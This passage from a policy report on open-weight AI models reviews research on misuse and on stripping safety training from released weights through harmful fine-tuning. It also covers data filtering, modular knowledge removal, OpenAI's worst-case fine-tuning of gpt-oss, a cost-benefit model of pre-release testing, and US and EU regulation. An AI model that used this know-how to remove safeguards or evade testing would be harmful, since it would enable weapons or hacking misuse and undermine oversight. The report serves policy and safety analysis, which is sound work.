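People who own their hardware escape these checks. A server with eight B300s needs a lot of power and cooling, and it costs several hundred thousand dollars, so the seller probably knows who bought it. A gaming computer draws no attention. Foreign governments have their own data centres, and a criminal may use hacked machines at a university or company.

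### Skill and materials

Some harms also need skilled hands and physical materials, which no model can supply. The most direct evidence for biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial by the research group Active Site. The researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of producing a virus. Some could use leading AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI models and 7 per cent of those without completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

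The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the models may have helped somewhat, though a trial of this size couldn't confirm it. They seem to help more with planning. In a test Anthropic ran in 2025, people who used Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet, though anyone carrying out such a plan would still have to grow the organism.

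Both studies used models from 2025, and K3 is stronger. It scores 93.5 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, while the best model in Epoch AI's August 2025 data scored 87. A written test can't show whether K3 would have changed the laboratory results, but the higher score is a reason not to rely on them for long. A trained biologist also needs less help than the novices did.

Materials are a separate obstacle that copied weights and cheaper chips don't remove. A would-be attacker needs a culture of the organism, or the DNA to make it, as well as equipment and somewhere to work. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a requested sequence is dangerous, and they can refuse the order whether or not the customer used AI.

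### Where the limits still help

For biological weapons, skill and materials probably matter much more than computing power. One good answer from K3 costs less than a tank of petrol, so the high price of accelerators offers hardly any protection against a small group with a laboratory.

Computing power matters more when an attacker needs thousands of agents working for weeks, for example to search many companies' systems for flaws or flood a country with personalised propaganda. Renting 190 B300s leaves contracts and payment records that a provider can check. The attacker could split the work among 24 servers from different companies, but would then need many accounts and risk discovery with each one.

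High rents do less to stop crimes that pay for themselves. At 50 cents per million tokens, each of the 10,000 agents costs $5 a day, so a scam that brings in $6 a day per agent makes a profit. To stop it, the police would need a provider to cut the operation off.

Making fake nudes of classmates requires almost none of these scarce things. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on an ordinary gaming card, the user needs little skill, and the only material needed is a photograph.

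## Making the weights less dangerous before release

Nobody can limit how many people hold a published model, but its developer can influence what every copy can do. If a model never learned how to grow a dangerous virus, its copies would be of little use to a terrorist trying to grow one. Such a limit is hard to maintain because anyone who downloads the weights can change them.

### Why refusals don't last

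Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests. They show it examples of these requests paired with refusals and adjust the weights until it refuses by itself. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it has learned in place. Fine-tuning can therefore remove the refusals without removing the knowledge.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. An automated judge scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1. Because attackers need a model that still works, the researchers counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. For every model, at least one attack pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and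 70 billion parameters reached 0.86 and 0.93 under one of the attacks, so larger models don't seem safer.

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may damage the safeguards without noticing.

A corrected version of a model reaches only those who choose to install it, and an attacker won't, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. The framework comes from Z.AI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Removing safeguards takes some skill, but one capable team can do it for everyone else.

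### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen such methods. Most are meant to stop harmful fine-tuning from working. The others let it work but make it ruin the model's general abilities, like a cash box that sprays ink over the banknotes when a thief forces it open.

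Several of the methods rehearse an attack during training. The developer starts with weights *θ*, simulates a short attack that turns them into *θ*′, and then adjusts *θ* to reduce

*L*(*θ*) + *λR*(*θ*′).

Here *L* measures how far the model falls short of being safe and useful as released, *R* measures how well the simulated attack succeeded, and *λ* sets how much *R* matters compared with *L*. After training against many simulated attacks, similar attacks should achieve little.

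But the developer has to choose the rehearsals before release, and the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. They did this at three settings, for a total of 72 runs.

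In all 72, the model ended up more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.37 on the same scale from 0 to 1. At the most aggressive setting, the six defended versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version.

One defence did hold on one model, where the score never rose above 0.07. But even before any attack, the defence had cut the share of general questions the model answered correctly from 66 to 43 per cent. A longer attack might also have broken the defence.

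Hossain and colleagues found a similar drawback with TAR, a well-known defence that simulates attacks during training. It lowered one model's worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model's score on the general knowledge test fell from about 45 per cent to 18 per cent. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Even so, few people would choose a model this damaged when they could download an undamaged one.

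Tamper resistance may still be worth having against accidents and half-hearted attempts. When Hossain and colleagues tuned the defences against a much weaker attack, the best one cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every score stayed at 0.82 or higher. This gap may explain why published claims look so much better than the results of independent tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training, while outside testers break the best ones within several hundred.

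### Leaving the knowledge out

Harmful fine-tuning takes little training mainly because it brings back abilities the model already has. If the developer removes a subject from the training text, the attacker has to teach it to the model, which should take much longer.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology. The researchers came from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without.

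A program first searched every document for words on a list taken from papers about dangerous biology. About 92 per cent of documents passed, and the strictest filter dropped the rest. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

The researchers then asked the models questions about weapons-related biology that isn't dangerous in itself. In the harder version of the test, where a model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

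The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

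This was a strong attack by the standards of earlier research, but it took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or about $93 at October's price for the somewhat weaker H100. A determined group could afford far more, and nobody has shown how much a filtered model would relearn from a million-dollar attack.

Filtering also failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, because the filtered models then answered well. A model that can search the web might find such passages by itself. Adding a second safeguard, called circuit breaking, helped by scrambling the model's internal processing of text on the dangerous subject, so that the model struggled to use the passage. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

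O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the information, a person could find it without the model. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires reading and combining hundreds of papers, which a capable model could do much faster than a novice.

The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models false information, rather than just leave them ignorant, by training them on biology papers rewritten to contain errors. This didn't work. The altered papers often raised the models' scores, perhaps by making them familiar with the subject.

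Removing some of the training data on a subject may achieve much less than removing all of it. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, it filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two models did about equally well on biology. They differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a model can learn a subject well enough from half the data.

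The results for small models also don't show what would happen with large ones. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a model that size might infer some of the missing facts from the ones it has.

### Keeping the knowledge in removable parts

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but that would nearly double the cost of training.

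Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both versions from one training run. The work was a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic. Their method, called GRAM, adds a small block of weights, or module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. The enlarged part of the layer then computes

*y* = *E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*x*) + …

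where *x* is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the core that handles everything general, and *E*₂, *E*₃ and so on are the modules. Each *m* is a switch, either 1 or 0.

When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, but the module does most of the learning. In the main experiment, the researchers updated the module every time and the core only about half the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights, keeping the complete version for vetted laboratories. Switching the module off would not be enough, because anyone who downloaded the file could switch it on again. The developer also needs to guard the complete version, since a thief who took it would have every module.

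Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus text on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. They scored a model on each subject by finding how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted the subject's text equally well. A score of 0.5 means the model predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

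Deleting a module lowered the model's score on the subject that module covered about as much as filtering the subject out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to normal. Because each of the four modules could be kept or deleted, one training run produced 16 possible models, which would have taken 16 runs with filtering.

GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training text. It scored 0.60 on the deleted subjects, meaning that the model predicted text on them as well as an ordinary model that had finished 60 per cent of its training. Filtering scored 0.85. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, and the whole model learns from them. In GRAM, the virology module seems to absorb much of what they contain, because it already specialises in similar text. Even with GRAM, though, the model kept much of its ability on the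 deleted subjects.

The recovery test was also much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because the attacker had only about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer. GRAM withstood the test about as well as filtering did, while further training mostly reversed a method meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computation to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

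They repeated the experiment with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subject. This is encouraging, but as Roland and colleagues point out in their summary, the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones, and an attacker cares about absolute ability.

Nobody has tried GRAM on a leading model or worked out how it interacts with the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The scores also measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help someone carry out a task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never use it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the same idea to models built from many experts, such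 as K3, by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that the developer can remove.

### Attacking your own model first

A developer needs to know before release what an attacker could get out of the weights, whatever it has done to make the model safer. Tests of the finished model can be badly misleading. For example, gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats only because it refused to answer them.

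OpenAI fine-tuned its own model, gpt-oss, for misuse. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch. They first cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. Then they trained one version, with access to the web, to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

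The biology version improved a lot, partly because it had stopped refusing requests. In OpenAI's own tests, it still trailed o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one test, where it led by a point. It generally matched or slightly beat the best open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The hacking version hardly improved. Without hints, both it and o3 failed every exercise that simulated breaking into a whole network.

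OpenAI rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI published the weights. METR (2025), an outside group that evaluates AI models, had reviewed the testing method but not whether the release was a good idea.

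A test like this can only show that the danger is at least as great as what the testers managed to produce. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple. An attacker can use better data and tools on the same weights years later. However, OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models in its comparison for misuse, so they may be more dangerous than they looked, and gpt-oss may have added even less danger than it appeared to.

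Marginal risk is also a misleading measure when many developers use it. Each can release a model slightly more dangerous than those already available and correctly say that it adds little risk, but these small increases can add up to a large one. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering a model's absolute danger as well.

The reassuring result on hacking is probably the most outdated. Gpt-oss failed mainly because it managed its time badly, used its tools poorly and abandoned promising approaches too soon. These are general weaknesses that every developer wants to fix. Little more than a year after the release of gpt-oss, GLM-5.3 was producing working attacks on Firefox.

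Tse and colleagues build on OpenAI's approach. They call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release and want developers to test other alterations too, such as compressing a model or merging it with another. Developers should also repeat the affected tests whenever they change the training data, the training methods or the tools a model can use. For medium-risk models, they recommend releasing in stages. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then offered it through an API, and published the weights last, so it could have stopped or reversed the release at any point before that final step.

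### Which dangers filtering suits

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares the methods available to developers. Two of the most important, according to the institute, are filtering the training data to reduce the danger and running full-access audits to measure it. In a full-access audit, testers can examine and alter the weights as an attacker would. The institute says attackers can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes. It considers content filters supplied with the weights useful against accidents but trivial to switch off. Keeping a high-risk model closed can be a strong defence.

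These are the best guesses of the institute's safeguards researchers. The institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so its support for filtering is not independent evidence. Zloczower and colleagues later supported its view of tamper resistance, reaching much the same conclusion with different tests.

Filtering makes most sense for knowledge that is precise and appears in relatively few documents. Advanced virology is the best example. A model is unlikely to learn the details of a laboratory technique from unrelated documents, and most users will never need them. A safeguard inside the weights is especially valuable here because a shortage of chips does little to prevent biological attacks. Filtering might also work for parts of chemistry and nuclear physics where the knowledge is similarly precise and rare, although there is less evidence for this.

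Filtering training data seems to work badly for preventing unwanted behaviour. Researchers have removed insults and other toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that being rude or willing to help with a crime takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text. Filtering probably works badly against scams and propaganda too, since they mostly require fluent writing.

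Hacking is the hardest ability to remove. A developer could remove papers on cybersecurity from the training data, and GRAM did lower models' ability to predict such papers. But finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on understanding programs, which is what many customers pay for. GLM-5.3 also got much of what it needed for the Firefox attacks from the published security fixes, which no filter on its training data could have removed. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to separate them.

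Developers of image models should leave abuse images out of the training data, but offenders undo this precaution when they fine-tune a model on such images.

These methods also can't change weights that are already public. If a developer filters virology out of its next model, somebody who wants help with a virus can use an older unfiltered model or a rival's. The filtering protects people only to the extent that those other models are worse at helping.

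## Where rules can still take hold

The effect a rule about AI models can have depends largely on when it applies. A developer has to filter dangerous text out of the data before training starts. Guarding the weights helps until somebody publishes them. A cloud company can refuse a customer only while the customer still needs its chips.

### From training to use

A model with open weights goes through six stages. A government can apply rules to different people at each stage, and it loses some of its options when the stage ends.

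| Stage | Who a rule can reach | What it can require | What is lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, chip sellers, data centres | Filtered data, reports on large runs, limits on chip sales | The cheapest chance to leave an ability out |
| Storage | The developer and a few hosts | Guarded weights, tests, reports of theft | Time to study the model while few people have it |
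| Release | The developer | A passed test, release in steps, or no publication | The power to withdraw the model |
| Hosting | Websites and cloud companies | Removal, records of where a file came from | Influence over everyone who has already downloaded it |
| Running | Cloud companies, owners of large clusters | Identity checks, records, refusal of service | Any outside view, once the model fits on a home computer |
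| Use | Product builders and users | Human approval of risky actions, logs, punishment for misuse | The chance to prevent the harm |

Rules on training usually apply above a certain amount of computation, which is easier to measure than danger. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains that anyone who deployed a model above that threshold without taking part in a government evaluation programme would face a penalty of $1 million a day, and that publishing an open-source system would count as deployment.

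A fixed threshold for training computation soon becomes outdated. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using a tenth of the computation after about 27 months. Size thresholds also miss small models that do harm in one narrow way. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* points out that the image models used to make fake nudes and child abuse images have well under 10 billion parameters, the minimum size its study covered.

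While the weights are in storage, the government can still act through the developer, as it did in the June 2026 suspension. One of two proposals in Congress that cover this stage, a draft called the Great American AI Act, would make large developers publish their plans for protecting the weights, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They would also have to publish a report on each new model by the time they deployed it. But the draft relies on private auditors and gives no federal agency a veto, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains.

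The other proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which reached the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and includes a testing requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Under the text from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), storing a model can be a source of catastrophic risk, as can developing, using or deploying it. A risk is catastrophic if it involves a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

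Release is the last stage at which one organisation decides for everybody, because control is then divided among many people and organisations. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es that legal duties should be divided in the same way. Developers would answer for testing and release, hosts for where files come from and whether they are intact, product builders for what a model may do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone.

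Rules for product builders work better against accidents than against crime. A model can write a command that deletes a company's database, but the command runs only if the product around the model has permission to run it, and a careful business can require a person's approval first. A criminal builds his own product and gives it every permission, so these rules hardly affect him, and the law can punish him only if the police catch him.

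### What a test is worth before release

A developer has to discover any danger before it publishes a model's weights, whereas it can still act on later discoveries if the model stays closed. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974, using the example of building on wilderness, that waiting has a value of its own when a step is irreversible and more information is on the way.

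A short calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit *B*. With probability *p* the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it also causes a loss *L*. On average, publishing without a test is worth

*B* − *pL*.

Now suppose that a test costs *c* and finds the danger, if there is one, with probability *d*. The developer doesn't publish a model that fails. The test changes the outcome only if the model is dangerous and the test finds this out, which has probability *pd*. The developer then gives up *B* but avoids *L*. Testing first is worth

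*B* − *pL* + *pd*(*L* − *B*) − *c*,

so it pays when *pd*(*L* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

Let the benefit be 100, the loss 10,000, the chance that the model is dangerous 2 per cent, the chance that the test finds the danger 50 per cent, and the cost of the test 5. The left side is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 9,900, or 99, which is about 20 times the cost. If the developer could recall the model in time to cap the loss at 150, the left side would be 0.02 × 0.5 × 50, or 0.5, and the test would not be worth its cost.

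| Situation | Loss if the model is dangerous | Value of a test that costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 10,000 | 99 |
| Closed model that the developer can recall | 150 | 0.5 |
| The same closed model, with a 5% chance that thieves steal and spread it | 642.5 on average | 5.4 |
| Published weights, but equally able models are already public | Less than 100 | 0 |

If models can be recalled, testing is worthwhile only when at least one in five is dangerous, but that threshold falls to one in a thousand if they can't. Closed models still need tests because recall may fail. Even a 5 per cent chance of theft makes the test just worth running (third row). A hacker could also do a lot of damage in the days before anyone notices.

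In the last row, the added loss is smaller than the benefit. The developer would publish even if the test found the danger, so the test isn't worth running.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula compares testing with publishing at once, but the developer could also keep the model closed. In the example, publishing untested is worth −100, testing first is worth −6, and not publishing is worth 0, so testing first is far better than publishing untested but still worse than not publishing. A model that has passed the test still has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, which is slightly too high when the possible loss is a hundred times the benefit. Testing and then publishing is better than not publishing only if the test finds at least 53 per cent of dangers. A poor test can therefore do harm if people treat a pass as permission to publish.

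False alarms are missing too. If the test wrongly fails a safe model with probability *f*, the developer loses the benefit of that model, and the condition becomes

*pd*(*L* − *B*) > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*.

If *f* is 10 per cent, the right side rises from 5 to 14.8, which is still far below 99, so the test remains worthwhile. But about nine out of ten models that failed would be harmless, and their developers would complain with good reason. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 10,000, the left side would be only 9, and false alarms would make the test no longer worthwhile.

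A 30-day delay would also lose about 8% of a model's first-year benefit, if that benefit comes evenly over the year. For published weights the wait would still be worth it, but a startup with one product and little money might not survive a long queue at the testing agency.

The hardest problem is that nobody knows *p* or *L*. The numbers in the example are illustrative, and a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no record from which to estimate them. But the conclusion doesn't depend on an extreme figure. If there are no false alarms and everything else stays the same, the test is worth running once the loss exceeds 600, or six times the benefit.

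The chance of finding a danger, *d*, is also easy to overestimate for open weights, because attackers can alter the model after the test. Testing open models is still useful because testers can remove the safeguards themselves and test what is left, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better answer to people who call such testing pointless than the one MacCarthy (2026) gives in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, that people can strip the safeguards from closed models as well. Testing without safeguards doesn't catch everything, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

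### Dangerous compared with what

The marginal-risk argument is simplest when equally able models are already public. Rishi Bommasani and other researchers at Stanford and Princeton made the argument central to the policy debate in 2023. According to ComplexDiscovery, they compared open releases with closed models and older tools such as web search, thought the evidence of added danger was thin compared with the alarm, and warned against blanket restrictions.

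*L* should measure only the danger a model adds, and *B* should be measured the same way. A tenth model that is as good as nine public ones adds little danger and little benefit, because people can already download the other nine. It would be a mistake to weigh the added danger of one model against the benefits of open weights in general.

Comparing an open release with closed models of equal ability can also make the added danger look smaller than it is. A closed model is a good substitute for an open one if the user is a student or a small business, but a much worse one for a terrorist, because the company that runs it can refuse him and keep records of his requests. The argument that a release adds little danger also doesn't apply to the first open model to cross a dangerous line, since nothing like it is public yet.

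NTIA relied on marginal risk when it advised the US government in July 2024. It considered restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them closely, and chose close monitoring. It said the government should not restrict the weights of powerful models "at this time" but should keep the ability to respond quickly. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a model crossed them. FedScoop quotes the agency as saying that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

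Monitoring can work even though release is irreversible, because the best closed models usually show what open ones will be able to do some months later, but the government would have to act during those months. NTIA wanted it to track the gap between open and closed models, among other things. That gap has since become small, and GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on Firefox. Under NTIA's own method, this evidence is a reason to reconsider the 2024 advice. By late 2026 the government still had no settled way to act on an open model before its release.

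### How much proof to require

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, and whether the model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. He opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He thinks testing should show whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. He also welcomes proposals to exempt weaker models, such as those from startups and universities.

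This position follows the calculation closely. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model and competes with companies that give theirs away. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He expects American restrictions to leave the world building on other countries' models. Buytaert worries that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would protect them from competition without making anyone safer. Exempting weaker models would reduce this problem, but it would not help a small company that builds a very capable one.

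The technology industry set out its position on 24 July 2026 in Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories at first and 235 by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed after the launch, but Anthropic did not sign. Many signatories profit from open models, by publishing them or by selling the chips and services they run on.

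The companies that signed the letter accept that developers can't control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harm is often sensible when a maker can recall its product, but published weights can't be recalled, and the harm that demonstrates the need for a rule may be the one the rule should have prevented. The companies also support rigorous evaluation, so signing the letter doesn't commit them to opposing mandatory tests.

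The signatories and Amodei disagree more clearly about who gains from wide access. The companies argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. Amodei doubts that this holds in general, and his main example is biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Each side may be right about a different field, since a defender can copy a software fix to millions of computers in a day but can't distribute a vaccine that way.

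Buytaert would require the most proof. He would block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

Buytaert's first condition, which requires clear evidence, is hard to reconcile with the example above, where publishing does more harm than good once the chance of danger exceeds 1 per cent. A 20 per cent chance would hardly be clear evidence, yet publishing would then be worth −1,900 on average. A defender of the condition could answer that the loss of 10,000 is a guess, and that officials allowed to block a release on slight suspicion could block almost anything. One compromise is to require little evidence for a test and much more for a ban. Buytaert allows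 for this, because his two conditions apply only to blocking a release.

### Opening a model in steps

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show it to be safe. Most models could stay fully open. For riskier models with clear scientific value, developers could let vetted researchers download the weights, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with their data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that doesn't release the weights. Some models might never become open.

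In May 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The same month, DeepSeek published an updated version of its open-weight model R1, which did better than Opus 4 on general tests. Those tests don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no shared standard for finding out.

Releasing a model in steps can be valuable even after it has passed its test. In the earlier example, publishing a model that has passed is worth about −1. Suppose the developer first offers it only as a service for several months. This reduces the benefit by 20 but reveals half of the remaining dangers, and recall limits any loss during that time to 150. The average result rises to about 28, because the developer learns from real use while it can still withdraw the model.

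Letting vetted researchers download the weights gives less protection than a sandbox or a service, because each researcher then has a copy. Meta released LLaMA this way, and the weights were on BitTorrent about a week later. If each of 200 approved researchers independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 87 per cent. Downloads should therefore come late in the process, and should go to very few people if a leak would be a disaster.

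### Using the delay

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that governments should try to stop the spread at all. She considers trying unrealistic and potentially authoritarian, and would instead make the most of what she calls adaptation buffers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes these as the time between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it is widely accessible. Society can use that time to prepare.

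An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute supports her scepticism with the history of nuclear weapons. Stopping their spread took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given ability at a given level of spread, which means lowering *L* in the calculation. If preparation cut the loss from 10,000 to 5,000, it would save 100 on average for an untested model, about as much as the test. After a test that misses half of all dangers, it would still save 50. Adaptation also reduces the harm from models the government never tested, including stolen and foreign ones.

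The main weakness of adaptation is the time it takes. Software companies can find and fix many flaws before open models catch up, and firms that make DNA to order could check their customers more carefully. Stockpiling vaccines or replacing old control systems in power stations takes longer. Rules that delay a release therefore help adaptation, and Toner's approach depends on them more than the title of her essay suggests. The extra time is wasted if nobody uses it to prepare, and a government that has just postponed a danger may feel less urgency about preparing for it.

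### European and American law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to treating release as the decisive step. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers who publish weights under a free licence don't have to supply technical documentation or information for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, as ComplexDiscovery explains.

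These exemptions do not apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold now under review, and the Commission can also designate models itself. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, whether or not it plans to publish them.

Kimi K3 probably crosses that line. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per active weight per token of training text. K3 uses about 104 billion weights for each token, so its training would reach 10²⁵ operations at around 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained K3's smaller predecessor, K2, on nearly that many.

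Even so, developers don't need the Commission's approval before publishing. The Commission can demand information, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since an order to recall published weights can't remove other people's copies, the threat of a fine has to deter developers before release. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, because monitoring misuse afterwards is difficult.

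American policy is almost the opposite. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for publishing a model. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, but Trump rejected it over concerns that it could reduce America's advantage.

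According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow, or the period is too short. The review may be less voluntary than it looks. MacCarthy points out that any company that refuses faces the threat of export controls, and Anthropic received its suspension order ten days after Trump signed.

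The White House's review of AI models leaves out open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese article relaying a Bloomberg report. Officials settled the framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

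The government therefore reviews models that their developers could withdraw and exempts models that nobody can withdraw, which is backwards by the earlier reasoning. The best defence is that new abilities usually appear first in the leading closed models, so the government can test those to learn what open models will soon do. That is useful for preparing, but it doesn't help if the first dangerous open model differs from the closed ones, or if the government has no power to delay it.

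In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration made a similar exception when it issued the first export control on model weights. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best published one. A company that needed a licence to send a model's weights to a foreign customer could therefore publish the same weights online without one.

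The Commerce Department exempted published model weights from its export rule because it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The exemption also covered the act of publishing. That was the one moment when a control could still have worked, since controlling exports of a file that is already public is pointless. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

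A stricter American law might also be challenged as unconstitutional. NTIA reports that some companies and campaigners consider publishing weights a form of free speech, since some courts have protected the publication of computer code. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. No court has settled whether publishing weights is protected, but a rule requiring a test would probably be easier to defend than one banning publication outright.

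### Developers in other countries

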